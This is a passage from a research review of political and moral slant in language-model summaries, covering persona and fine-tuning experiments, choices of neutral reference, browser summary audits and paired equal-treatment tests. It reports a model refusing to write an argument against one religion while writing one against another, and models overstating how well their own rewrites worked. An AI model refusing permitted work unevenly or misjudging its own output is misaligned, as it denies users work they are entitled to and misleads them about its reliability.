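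The human ratings are stronger evidence. Sixty-two crowd workers highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated how well each summary preserved them. They rated the classifier-guided summaries 0.25 points higher than the plain ones, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was 1.13 points among eight media and communication researchers, who each rated the summaries of three articles. With only 24 articles, the researchers' ratings showed no reliable difference between the four prompts that asked for moral framing.

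The crowd's ratings did not correlate significantly with the number of moral words in a summary. The annotator-guided summaries kept the most moral words, but both groups of raters scored the classifier-guided ones higher on average. Liscio and colleagues suggest that a long list of required words may leave too little room for the article's main points.

### Judgments that disappear and judgments that appear

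A plain summary can remove moral judgments that the article made or quoted. When researchers labeled experts' comments on the summaries, loss of moral framing accounted for 58 percent of the labels for plain summaries, compared with 2 percent for classifier-guided ones. The loss was greatest in quotations. The articles averaged 2.33 quotations containing a moral word, and the plain summaries averaged 0.38. Liscio and colleagues give the example of an article that quotes environmental groups strongly condemning an American climate plan. Summarizing this as "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but it would leave out how harshly they judged it.

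A default summary may leave out moral judgments that appear in the source article, which complicates comparing other summaries with it. Suppose the cleaner in the wage article had also called the old wage shameful. A default summary might report only that she welcomed the rise, while a care-based summary quoted her criticism. Compared with the default, the care-based summary would seem to have added a moral judgment, even though the judgment came from the article. However, closeness to the source article is also a debatable standard of neutrality.

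Models can also add moral language to neutral passages. One expert complained that a summary called some revelations "a blow for the Trump campaign", which the article never said. Such additions made up 23 percent of the labels for self-guided summaries, 17 percent for annotator-guided ones and 14 percent for direct ones, but only 2 to 3 percent for plain and classifier-guided ones. These percentages come from small counts, with 23 percent representing 11 of 47 labels and 2 percent representing one of 41.

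Liscio and colleagues warn that models without proper guidance may project their own moral biases onto neutral text. A simpler possibility is that an instruction to preserve moral framing implies that the article has some, so the model adds it where there is none. Poor word lists could also contribute, since the models' own lists matched the annotators' choices much less closely than the classifier's did. But models also added moral framing when using the annotators' list, so errors in the lists cannot explain all the additions.

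A summary can quote a source's words and still change the judgment they expressed. In one article, protesters called it "very regrettable" that the United States had "taken a negative stand". The self-guided summary said they called the plan a "regrettable" and "negative" stand, quoting each word separately. In the article, "negative" described the American position, but the summary turned it into a second criticism.

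### What political experiments can tell us about moral viewpoints

No published experiment seems to have given a model a moral viewpoint and then asked it for a summary. The closest ones used other tasks. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) used prompts to make GPT-3 stress one moral foundation, then tested whether this changed how much the model would donate to charity. Yuan and colleagues used a political questionnaire, and *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) used a moral one.

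Given the political results, a moral viewpoint would likely change a summary's emphasis. In Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia experiment, the conservative persona made rulers more prominent even in articles about Babylon, an emphasis close to the authority foundation. An instruction to stress authority would probably have a similar effect on a summary, at least where the source contains suitable facts.

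The results on political viewpoints do not show how much a moral viewpoint would change a summary or which facts a model would drop. A summary from a conservative viewpoint is not equivalent to one based on authority or loyalty, because a party label also brings in policies, politicians and slogans. Models defaulted to the center in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, but that does not mean they would be reluctant to adopt a moral viewpoint. Few readers object to compassion, so a model might write a care-based summary more readily than a right-wing one, though nobody has tested this.

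An experiment could separate the effect of the party label from that of the moral viewpoint by testing every combination of the two. A model would summarize the wage article as a liberal or a conservative who stresses either care or fairness, many times for each combination and always at the same length. If the exemption for small firms appears more often in the fairness-based summaries for both parties, the moral viewpoint has changed which facts the model includes. If it appears more often only when the party changes, the party label is responsible.

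Counting moral words in a summary would be a poor substitute for checking its facts. Wang and Inbar note that earlier studies linking ideology to moral language gave inconsistent results, depending on the dictionary used. One word list that Mokhberian and colleagues reproduce puts "immigrant" and "foreign" among the negative words for loyalty, so a count based on it would make a neutral summary of an immigration article seem to be about betrayal.

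## Following an instruction to slant versus adopting a viewpoint

A model may slant a summary because it was told to, so the slant alone does not show that the model has adopted a viewpoint. One-sided text about the wage article could come from any of three acts.

| Act | What the model receives | Possible summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what a side says | "Summarize what supporters of the rise say." | Supporters say the rise will help workers pay their rent. |
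| Writing as an advocate on request | "Summarize the article in favor of the rise." | About 12,000 workers will get higher pay. A cleaner says the rise will cover her rent. |
| Carrying a viewpoint into a plain task | A description of the model as a left-wing union organizer, and later "Summarize the article." | About 12,000 workers will get higher pay. A cleaner says the rise will cover her rent. |

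The advocate's summary and the union organizer's summary are identical, so a researcher has to look at what the model received to tell them apart.

### Reporting what a side says

Deas and McKeown tested how well eleven models summarize each side of mixed political commentary. The passages covered 907 topics and came from The Flip Side, a publication that adds its own short summary of each side. Each model received the left- and right-leaning passages in alternating order and wrote one sentence for each side. It did this twice, once starting with a left-leaning passage and once with a right-leaning one.

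Six political science students rated the human-written summaries and the summaries from three models. The table gives average scores for how accurately a summary conveyed the side's stance, how strongly the side held it, and the side's reasons for it.

| Written by | Stance | Intensity | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
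| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the human writers, but its summaries were also about twice as long, which left more room for reasons.

Deas and McKeown conclude that all the models struggled to stay faithful to the intended side. The evidence is weak because it rests on automatic scores. On one of these measures, a left summary about Attorney General William Barr scored 0.8 and the matching right summary scored 94.4, though neither contained a noticeable error. The models also scored far below a baseline of sentences copied from the passages, but copied sentences necessarily agree with their source.

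The study has firmer results on which passages the models used. The most capable models took more of their wording from the side they were summarizing. Mistral 7B and two older models took about equally from both sides, while BART, also an older model, took more from right-leaning passages whichever side it was summarizing. Every model drew most heavily on the first passage. A summary of the left's position may therefore be full of right-wing arguments only because the model could not tell the sides apart, or because a right-leaning passage came first.

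### From a slanted summary to an adopted viewpoint

Here, a model has adopted a viewpoint if that viewpoint shapes its work on tasks that do not call for one. This definition concerns only behavior. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses "ideology" to mean stable patterns in the positions a model expresses, without claiming that the model has beliefs.

The argument from a slanted summary to an adopted viewpoint has three premises:

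1. The summary departs from the model's default summary in the direction of the viewpoint.
2. Nobody asked for the departure.
3. Copied cue words from the prompt do not explain it.

Unless the summary shifts toward the viewpoint, the change could be chance or a general loss of quality. If somebody asked for slant, the instruction is enough to explain the change. If the prompt contains "traditional American values" and the summary repeats the phrase, the model may have copied it without changing how it treats the article.

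Most experiments on political summaries can't show whether adopting a viewpoint changes a summary, because the researchers asked for the slant. Kennedy and colleagues named a target perspective in the prompt, and Vijay and colleagues asked for pro-Democratic and pro-Republican versions. Panchagnula and colleagues also put partisan phrases in their C-SPAN prompts, which could have cued the slant. In the Swiss court experiment, the researchers told the models writing as defense attorneys to present favorable facts. These studies show how well models can slant a summary on request, which a model with no viewpoint of its own could also do.

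The personas in Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia experiment are largely writing instructions, although they look more like viewpoints. The left-leaning persona includes instructions on what to foreground and to frame developments "in terms of equity, power, and underrepresented voices". The conservative persona specifies "stability, heritage, and the preservation of proven structures". Neither persona describes a person whose opinions might happen to affect an article.

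Some of the differences that the researchers counted could also come from models copying cue words from the personas. "Marginalized" appears in the left-leaning persona and on several of the word lists used to measure progressive framing. "Stability" and "order" appear in the conservative persona and on the list for favorable views of colonialism. Copying is a poor explanation for other results, such as the extra mentions of Lincoln or the word "plunder", because neither persona contains them.

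The baseline prompt for these articles also asks for "professional, neutral paragraphs", so a model that receives it with a partisan persona has conflicting instructions. If its article is slanted, it may have adopted the viewpoint, or it may only have given the persona's instructions more weight.

### How far personas shift questionnaire answers

Many studies of political personas use questionnaires instead of summaries. The largest described here, by Bernardelle and colleagues, tested 200,000 personas and collected more than 260 million answers. The table shows how far the average positions of four of the models moved on the Political Compass Test when the researchers added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to the personas. The test's scales run from −10 to 10, and positive numbers mean further right or more authoritarian.

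| Model | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label had the larger effect in most cases, perhaps because the models' answers were mostly left-libertarian before the researchers added any label.

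Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the test's scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. On average, switching an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points, and doing the same with a social answer moves the social score by 0.47. Llama-3.1-70B's shift under the right-authoritarian label is therefore equivalent to reversing about four of the 18 economic answers and 15 of the 43 social ones.

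Some of the smaller shifts are no bigger than the effect of rewording the prompt. The left-libertarian label moved Mistral-7B by 1.25 points on the social scale, but rewording the prompt moved it by an average of 1.51.

Giving a model a label such as "right-authoritarian" is effectively a request for right-authoritarian answers, so these shifts also don't show a model slanting its answers unasked. The personas without labels are more informative. Those concerned with business tended to move the answers to the economic right, and those concerned with history moved them to the left. Some of the descriptions mention politics, as in "a socialist historian from Oxford", but the pattern suggests that a developer could give a model a political lean just by describing its job.

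### Whether those shifts predict slanted summaries

None of these studies measured both questionnaire answers and summaries under the same personas, so it is unknown whether one predicts the other. Research on other tasks suggests the link is weak.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether models carry a viewpoint into a task that doesn't ask for one, in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They used the questionnaire to find the most politically extreme personas, then had six models label content as harmful or harmless under those personas. Overall accuracy barely changed, but personas with different politics differed in how readily they labeled content harmful. On a politically targeted task, the models tended to defend their persona's side. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed these differences, much as measuring coverage missed the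 difference between the two slanted wage summaries.

This result comes closer to meeting all three premises than any of the summary experiments. But the persona was still in the prompt when the model labeled the content, so the model could have treated it as a request to judge as that person would.

Debevc and colleagues found less carry-over. In their test of hate-speech detection, personas had little effect compared with model size and the group targeted. They conclude that a persona's position on the political compass does not translate simply into bias on other tasks. They also found that models' positions on questionnaires changed systematically when they wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option. Summaries are free text, so multiple-choice answers may be a particularly poor guide to how a model writes them.

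The effect of a persona also depends on the material. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six models to respond as a left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse a text. For tweets about the war in Ukraine that used persuasion techniques such as name-calling, the left-leaning persona averaged 2.41 and the right-leaning one 3.43. The gap was half as large for news passages that used the same techniques, with averages of 3.04 and 3.55.

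A researcher could test the link directly by having one model summarize the same articles under each of 100 personas that span the questionnaire's range. If the personas with the most right-wing answers also produced the most right-leaning fact balance, the questionnaire would be a useful shortcut for predicting the slant of summaries. Otherwise, researchers could infer little about summaries from its results.

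### Viewpoints that come from training

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test than a persona because the prompt can be "Summarize this article", without a request for slant or any cue words. Experiments that train a current model toward a viewpoint and then give it an ordinary summarizing task are hard to find. The program trained on Vox and Breitbart comes close, but it could only select sentences from an article.

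Graham and colleagues tested their trained models mainly with questions, but their results make it plausible that a viewpoint learned in training would carry over into summaries. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty examples of workplace advice that explained individual problems in structural terms moved it to the left on unrelated subjects. This shift was about 90 percent as large as the shift from training on 200 left-leaning economics answers. When the researchers instead gave the model a persona in the system prompt, its tone changed strongly but its ideology shifted less coherently.

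Even fine-tuning does not rule out shallow word associations. Graham and colleagues asked their models about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose "right", "clockwise" and similar options 47 percent of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose them 54 to 55 percent of the time, and models trained on left-leaning economics 39 to 42 percent. Economic views have no bearing on physical directions, so some of what looks like ideology may be an association with the words "left" and "right".

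How deeply a model takes on a character seems to depend on how it was trained. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the personas of historical figures such as Darwin. They tested the models on false statements that the character would have believed, for instance that light travels through an invisible "aether". They used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model represented each statement as true.

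After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B nearly always identified itself as the character. But the probe's score for the false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The model stood by the beliefs 14 percent of the time when challenged, and reasoned from them 35 percent of the time when answering a further question. A more thorough method added training on a written account of the character's worldview and on self-descriptions in character. With this method, the probe's score rose by 0.12, and the model stood by the beliefs 62 percent of the time and reasoned from them 70 percent of the time.

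These results suggest that a persona prompt or light fine-tuning mostly makes a model play a role, while deeper training is more likely to affect other tasks. But the results concern factual beliefs, and a model can slant a summary without holding any false beliefs. For example, it could represent the loss of 300 jobs as true and still leave it out.

### An experiment that would separate the cases

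A model described as a left-wing union organizer may slant its summary even when the user asks only for a summary, because it takes the persona as an unspoken request for slant. To distinguish this from an adopted viewpoint, a researcher could independently vary whether the model has a viewpoint and whether the user explicitly asks for a neutral summary.

The table shows invented results for two models that summarize the wage article many times in each condition. The numbers are average fact balances, where positive values mean the summaries favor the rise.

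| | No viewpoint, plain request | No viewpoint, neutral request | Left viewpoint, plain request | Left viewpoint, neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Model B | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.50 | +0.40 |

With a plain request, the viewpoint adds 0.40 to both models' scores, so an experiment with only plain requests could not distinguish them. When the user asks for neutrality, the viewpoint adds only 0.05 to model A's score (0.10 − 0.05) but 0.35 to model B's (0.40 − 0.05). Model A seems to have treated the viewpoint as a request and dropped it when the user asked for something else. Model B kept applying the viewpoint even though the user had asked for neutrality.

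Model B's result could still have other explanations. The model might give a persona in the system prompt priority over the user's request, or it might be bad at writing neutrally once the prompt mentions politics. The persona should therefore describe a person and contain no writing instructions, unlike the personas in the encyclopedia experiment. The researcher should also repeat the test with a model that got its viewpoint from fine-tuning, since that model would have no persona in its prompt.

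The researcher could check for copying by adding a condition in which the prompt contains the persona's political phrases but not its viewpoint, for example in a list of words to spell-check. If these summaries lean as far as those written under the persona, the phrases are enough to explain the slant.

### Whether the cause matters to readers

Someone might reply that the cause of an omission makes no difference. If a summary leaves out the 300 lost jobs, the reader does not learn about them, whether the model was following an instruction or had adopted a viewpoint. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* similarly argues that a model's ideology matters only through its effect on people.

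This is a good reason to measure slant in all summaries, including those where the model only followed instructions. But the same text can mislead someone who asked for a plain summary without misleading someone who asked for the case in favor of the rise, because the second reader knows it is one-sided.

The fix also depends on the cause. A reader can remove most of model A's slant by asking for a neutral summary, but that request barely helps with model B. If the viewpoint comes from a hidden persona, the developer has to remove or disclose that persona, and if it comes from training, changing the prompt may not be enough.

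## What can serve as a neutral reference

In the last example, model B's fact balance of +0.40 counted as a lean only because 0 counted as neutral. Researchers need a reference to measure how far a viewpoint moved a model. The five main candidates are the source article, a human-written summary, an editor's account of left, center and right coverage, the model's default summary, and the midpoint between two opposed summaries.

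A neutral reference is hard to choose partly because "neutral" has two meanings. A summary can be neutral because it adds no slant to the article, or because it favors neither side. The two meanings are equivalent for a balanced article, but a summary that adds no slant to a one-sided editorial will be as one-sided as the editorial.

### The source article

The source article can serve as the reference because it stays the same for every viewpoint and contains every fact that a faithful summary could include. With the article as the reference, nobody has to decide what a fair account would look like. If a summary leans further than its article, the extra lean came from the model or its instructions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* used the original speeches as its reference.

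Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P^3SUM*, argued that a good summary should preserve the author's political perspective, not neutralize it. They had six models of the time summarize 500 news articles, and a classifier labeled every article and summary as left, center or right. More than half of the summaries got a different label from their article, and about a quarter drifted to a partisan extreme.

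Instructions to preserve the author's stance had mixed effects. The share of the model Falcon's summaries that kept the article's label rose from 40.8 to 46.6 percent in one collection but fell from 41.5 to 39.6 percent in another. The researchers also built a system that repeatedly checked its draft against the article's label and corrected it, but it still matched the label only about 55 percent of the time.

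These models are long out of date. In Xia and colleagues' 2026 audit, browsers nearly always kept neutral articles neutral. But that audit used a different judge, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

The main objection to using the source as a neutral reference is that it may be slanted itself. If an article never quotes a worker, a summary that never quotes one will look neutral.

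The difference in length between an article and its summary also causes problems. Each of the three wage summaries in the first section contains four of the article's eight facts, so all three have 50 percent coverage when the article is the reference, and this measure can't distinguish them. A classifier may also label a long text and a short one differently for reasons unrelated to politics, since one loaded word affects the label more in a sentence than in a thousand words. Researchers could estimate this effect by cutting articles down to a few randomly chosen sentences and counting how often the label changes.

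### A human-written summary

Researchers have long trained and scored summarization programs against human-written summaries. Such a summary has the right length, and its writer has already decided what matters most. It also doesn't share the tendencies of the model being tested.

Liu and colleagues checked whether these summaries preserve the politics of their articles. The table shows the percentage of summaries whose political label differed from their article's in two well-known collections, CNN/DM (stories from CNN and the Daily Mail) and XSum (BBC stories with one-sentence summaries).

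| Change from article to summary | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Right to left | 20.6 | 5.0 |
| One step left | 13.2 | 3.8 |
| None | 43.0 | 39.2 |
| One step right | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| Left to right | 7.4 | 37.8 |

By this measure, the human-written summaries changed the article's stance in 57 to 60.8 percent of cases, so they were no more faithful than the models' summaries.

The XSum figures are doubtful. They imply that more than a third of the BBC's summaries turned a left-wing article into a right-wing one. The labels of articles and summaries matched only 39.2 percent of the time, and they would match a third of the time if they were unrelated and all three labels were equally common. The classifier was trained on American news outlets, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes. Classifier errors on single British sentences are a more likely explanation than BBC journalists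 reversing the politics of their own stories.

A better reason for caution is that a summary written by one person reflects only that person's judgment. Researchers could ask several people with different politics to each choose four facts from the wage article. If nearly everyone chose the vote, the 12,000 workers and the job losses but disagreed on the fourth fact, a model's choice of fourth fact would be weak evidence of slant.

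A slanted reference can also influence the models that learn from it. Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT an article with its human-written summary, then asked it to summarize the same article. When the human-written summary leaned further right than the article, ChatGPT's summary was more likely to do so too, and summaries that leaned further left had a similar effect. Human-written summaries may still be better references, since Pastorino and Moosavi found that models' summaries were often framed more heavily.

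### An editor's account of left, center and right coverage

An editor who starts from opposing articles depends less on any one writer's politics. A fact that outlets on both sides report is hard to dismiss as partisan. Loaded words are also easier to spot when another outlet describes the same thing differently. After a fatal shooting in Portland, for instance, one outlet called the dead man a "protester" in its headline and another called him a "victim".

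AllSides, the company whose ratings several of these studies use, publishes summaries of news events that can serve as a neutral reference. *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,564 of them, each with a left, a center and a right article about the same event, and trained models to turn the three articles into a summary like the one by AllSides.

One set covers an investigation of Donald Trump by congressional Democrats. The right-leaning article begins "Democrats are desperate to take down President Donald Trump". In the AllSides account, House Democrats launched a broad probe and requested documents from 81 agencies and individuals.

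Lee and colleagues scored framing by looking up a summary's words in a dictionary that rates how pleasant and how emotionally intense words are. They added up the intensity of the clearly pleasant and unpleasant words, but skipped any word that also appeared in the AllSides account. Without this rule, a plain report of a riot would look biased because "riot" is an unpleasant word. In a test with 50 pairs of summaries, the score matched the majority of human raters on which summary was more biased 80 percent of the time.

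The same rule prevents the score from detecting slant in the reference. If an editor wrote that the council "forced through" the wage rise, a model could repeat the phrase without penalty. The score also does not detect omissions, because leaving out the 300 jobs adds no emotional words.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor AllSides claims that the editors' accounts are a gold standard of neutrality. AllSides (2026) says that its writing team has left, center and right members, but that everyone is biased, "including us". It sometimes publishes an account without articles from one side because that side's outlets have ignored the story. According to AllSides' *We Rated Our Own Bias* (2025), about 12 percent of its accounts had no center article.

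A center article is not necessarily neutral. AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019) describes a center outlet as one that does not predictably lean either way. Such an outlet may still omit important perspectives.

Raters also disagree about where the center is. AllSides rates the Associated Press as left, while Xia and colleagues counted it as center, using scores from another company, Media Bias/Fact Check. Their study treated scores between −3.5 and +3.5 as center, which put five outlets each on the left, center and right. CNN, NBC News and the Guardian scored −3.6, and the libertarian magazine Reason scored 3.8. With limits of −4 and +4, the same 15 outlets would have been two left, nine center and four right.

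People also disagree about whether balance is the right goal. *Bias Busters* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review article, cites a 2022 survey in which 76 percent of American adults said journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage. Only 44 percent of journalists agreed. Someone who rejects equal coverage may think that giving a weak claim equal space favors it.

Strict editorial rules do not avoid the problem. According to CJR, USAFacts, a site that presents government data, uses few adjectives, interviews nobody and rarely covers government projections. An editor who applied these rules to the wage article would drop the cleaner, the restaurant owner and probably the forecast of 300 lost jobs. The editor might keep the figure of 12,000 workers because it counts the people the law covers. That account would have a fact balance of +1, the same as the left-conditioned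 summary.

### The model's default summary

A default summary comes from the same model as the viewpoint-conditioned one, covers the same article and can be the same length, so any consistent difference between them probably comes from the viewpoint. The default summary is also what an ordinary user would have received. The main objection is that it may already lean to one side.

Vijay and colleagues tested this with four models from 2023, using their collection of articles on abortion, gun control, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. For each model and topic, they trained one classifier to tell pro-Democratic summaries from default ones, and another to tell pro-Republican summaries from default ones. Their index is

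accuracy on Democratic versus default − accuracy on Republican versus default.

If the default summaries resemble the pro-Democratic ones, the first accuracy is lower than the second and the index is negative. For example, accuracies of 55 and 58 percent give an index of −3 points.

| Model | Average index | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −4.86 | −6.14 | −2.98 |
| PaLM 2 | −3.95 | −9.49 | −0.89 |
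| Mistral-7B | −2.46 | −3.51 | −1.14 |
| Vicuna-7B | −0.04 | −0.96 | +1.33 |

The overall average was −2.83 points, and 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic had negative scores. The lowest score, −9.49, was for PaLM 2 on gun control. Vijay and colleagues conclude that the default summaries favor the Democratic side.

The pattern is consistent, but it has other possible explanations. The classifiers often did little better than guessing, which would give 50 percent accuracy. On abortion, their accuracies ranged from about 52 to 69 percent, so the index is a small difference between two mostly weak results.

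A model may also write its pro-Republican summaries in a more exaggerated style. They would then be easier to tell from the default summaries, and the index would be negative even if the default were halfway between the parties. Length could have a similar effect for LLaMA, whose default summaries averaged 155 words, its pro-Democratic ones 164 and its pro-Republican ones 169. Length does not explain PaLM 2's result, because its pro-Democratic summaries differed more in length from the default than its pro-Republican ones did.

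The articles themselves may have leaned left. Vijay and colleagues found them through Google News, and AllSides reports that 63 percent of the articles Google News featured in 2023 came from liberal outlets. The study's articles may have had a different mix, but if they did lean left, a faithful default summary would resemble the pro-Democratic version even if the model added no slant.

### What browsers do by default

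Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each default summary with its own article. They collected 13,777 political articles from five left, five center and five right outlets and had Chrome, Edge and Comet summarize each one, producing 41,331 summaries. The browsers softened 41.2 percent of pro-Republican articles but only 22.6 percent of anti-Republican ones, partly because summaries lose praise more easily than criticism (see the section on framing).

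In the 20 articles that the researchers read, criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans, which made it easier to play down in a summary. In the full dataset, 27 percent of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while 14 percent of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

This plausibly explains why browsers softened criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans. It explains less well why Edge softened praise of Republicans significantly more often than praise of Democrats. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary" but sometimes replaces "concise" with "neutral". It did so for 6.6 percent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of pro-Democratic ones, which suggests that it handles the two kinds of article differently.

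The percentages also give a misleading idea of the overall effect on Republicans, because 4,203 articles were anti-Republican and only 835 were pro-Republican. The average browser therefore softened about 950 hostile articles and 344 favorable ones. On a scale from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favorable), the average stance toward Republicans was −0.24 in the articles and between −0.20 and −0.21 in the summaries. Someone who read only summaries of pro-Republican articles would miss much of the praise, but the summaries as a whole were slightly less hostile to Republicans than the articles were.

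The average default summary was close in ideology to the average article. On a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), the articles averaged −0.02, Comet's summaries 0.00, Chrome's −0.01 and Edge's −0.06.

These averages combine topics with quite different results. The browsers gave left-leaning summaries to 10 percent of neutral articles on immigration and right-leaning summaries to 2 percent. They also softened 36 percent of right-leaning immigration articles and 16 percent of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they softened a larger share of left-leaning articles (45 percent) than of right-leaning ones (33 percent). A researcher who uses default summaries as the reference should therefore measure their lean separately for each topic. The judge, GPT-5.2, matched a human annotator's ideology labels 80 percent of the time in a sample of 25 articles and their summaries,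 so small differences should be treated with caution.

Liscio and colleagues found that default summaries lose much of an article's moral language, but a softer summary is not necessarily more neutral. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that rewriting partisan news made people more receptive to the other side's content only when the rewrite addressed its ideological framing, not when it just softened the language. The models also overestimated how well their rewrites worked, so asking a model whether its default summary is neutral is a poor check.

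### The midpoint between opposed summaries

Researchers can average the scores of a left-wing and a right-wing summary instead of choosing a neutral text. This treats both sides alike, and nobody has to write a fair account. Phan and colleagues used a version of this idea to train a model to answer political questions more evenly. For each topic, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, and gave the highest reward for balance to answers that a judge placed midway between them.

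The midpoint depends on how extreme the two texts are. If a model writes mild left-wing summaries and extreme right-wing ones, the midpoint moves to the right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the sample answers lean to one side, the trained model would too. They also note that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates and recommends policy.

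A midpoint can also be inaccurate. If one side says the wage rise will eliminate 300 jobs and the other says 3,000, the midpoint is 1,650, a number that neither side believes and no study supports. A midpoint also leaves out facts that both sides ignore. Both conditioned wage summaries omit the two-year phase-in, so a summary halfway between them would omit it too.

### How the reference changes the result

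Suppose a model summarizes many articles about wage rises. Its left-wing summaries have an average fact balance of +0.30 and its right-wing summaries −0.10, where a positive balance means the facts favor the rise. The table shows how far each viewpoint seems to move the model, measured against each of four invented references.

| Reference | Its fact balance | Left-wing shift | Right-wing shift | Gap between the summaries |
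|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source articles | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Default summaries | +0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Midpoint | +0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Editor's accounts | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The gap is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40 whatever the reference, so a researcher can show that the viewpoint matters without any neutral text. But the reference determines which viewpoint has the larger effect. The left-wing viewpoint does when the reference is the source articles or the default summaries, and the right-wing viewpoint does when it is the editor's accounts. The midpoint can't be used for this comparison because it makes the two shifts equal by definition.

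If *L* is the score of the left-wing summaries, *R* that of the right-wing summaries and *N* that of the reference, the difference between the two shifts is

(*L* − *N*) − (*N* − *R*) = *L* + *R* − 2*N*.

Both shifts are measured from the reference, so an error in the reference changes the difference between them by twice as much. With the default summaries as the reference, the left-wing shift is larger by 0.30 − 0.10 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. If the true score of the default summaries were +0.10 instead of +0.05, that difference would disappear. A researcher who claims that a model is easier to push left than right should therefore report the result with more than one reference.

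### Paired tests of equal treatment

Another approach is to give a model two tasks that differ only in which side they concern, and check whether it treats them alike. Zhou and Tan, in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles and compared the resulting summaries. They found consistent differences. For example, the summaries emphasized Trump less than Biden when the article was otherwise the same. They didn't need a neutral summary because they compared the two versions with each other.

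Swapping real names can create false or strange articles, such as one in which Biden gives a speech that Trump is known to have given. A model may react to the mismatch rather than to the politician's party, so invented politicians would make a cleaner test.

Phan and colleagues applied the paired approach to political questions. They asked models to argue for and against each topic in 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but refused to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering to criticize specific doctrines and movements instead.

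A judge model scored the answers on two measures. Sentiment Consistency compares the tone and framing of the two answers in a pair, and Helpfulness Consistency measures how fully the model did what the user asked. The researchers needed both because a model can do well on either one for the wrong reason. Vague, heavily hedged answers on every topic would be consistent in tone but unhelpful, and a model that argued whatever the user wanted would be helpful but could still use different rhetorical tricks for each side.

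| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The training greatly improved both scores, but Helpfulness Consistency does not directly measure equal treatment, because the judge rates each answer separately and the researchers average the ratings. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50 percent, the same as a model that partly helped both. Comparing the average for each side would show the difference.

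These prompts asked for arguments, not summaries, but researchers could adapt the method. They could write an article about an invented mayor who broke a spending limit, then make two copies that differ only in whether the mayor is a Democrat or a Republican. The model would write many pro-Democratic summaries of the copy with the Democratic mayor and many pro-Republican summaries of the other. If it left out the broken limit in seven of ten pro-Democratic summaries but only four of ten pro-Republican ones, and the difference held up over many articles, it would be protecting Democrats more than Republicans.

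Equal treatment does not make the summaries fair. A model that always left out the broken limit would pass this test and still mislead its readers. The two conditioned wage summaries would also pass a simple version of the test, because each omits both facts that count against its side.

Paired tests still require a judgment about what counts as a fair pair. Someone who thinks Islam and Christianity occupy similar positions in American politics will see GPT-5.5's answers as a double standard, while someone who thinks a religious minority is more vulnerable to attack may see a reason for the difference. The mayor test is less open to this dispute because its two copies differ only in the party label.

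## How slant is detected and measured

A model can slant a summary through which facts it keeps, how it words them and whom it puts first, so researchers have to measure all three and rule out other causes. The table lists the steps and the error each one guards against.

| Step | What the researcher does | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Generate | Gets left, right and default summaries of the same articles, several times each and at equal length | Mistaking a lucky draw or a longer text for slant |
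| 2. Split | Breaks every article and summary into atomic facts | Giving one score to a sentence that is half right |
| 3. Match | Looks for each fact of the article and the reference in the summary, and for each fact of the summary in the article | Overlooking omissions, or counting an invented claim as a choice of facts |
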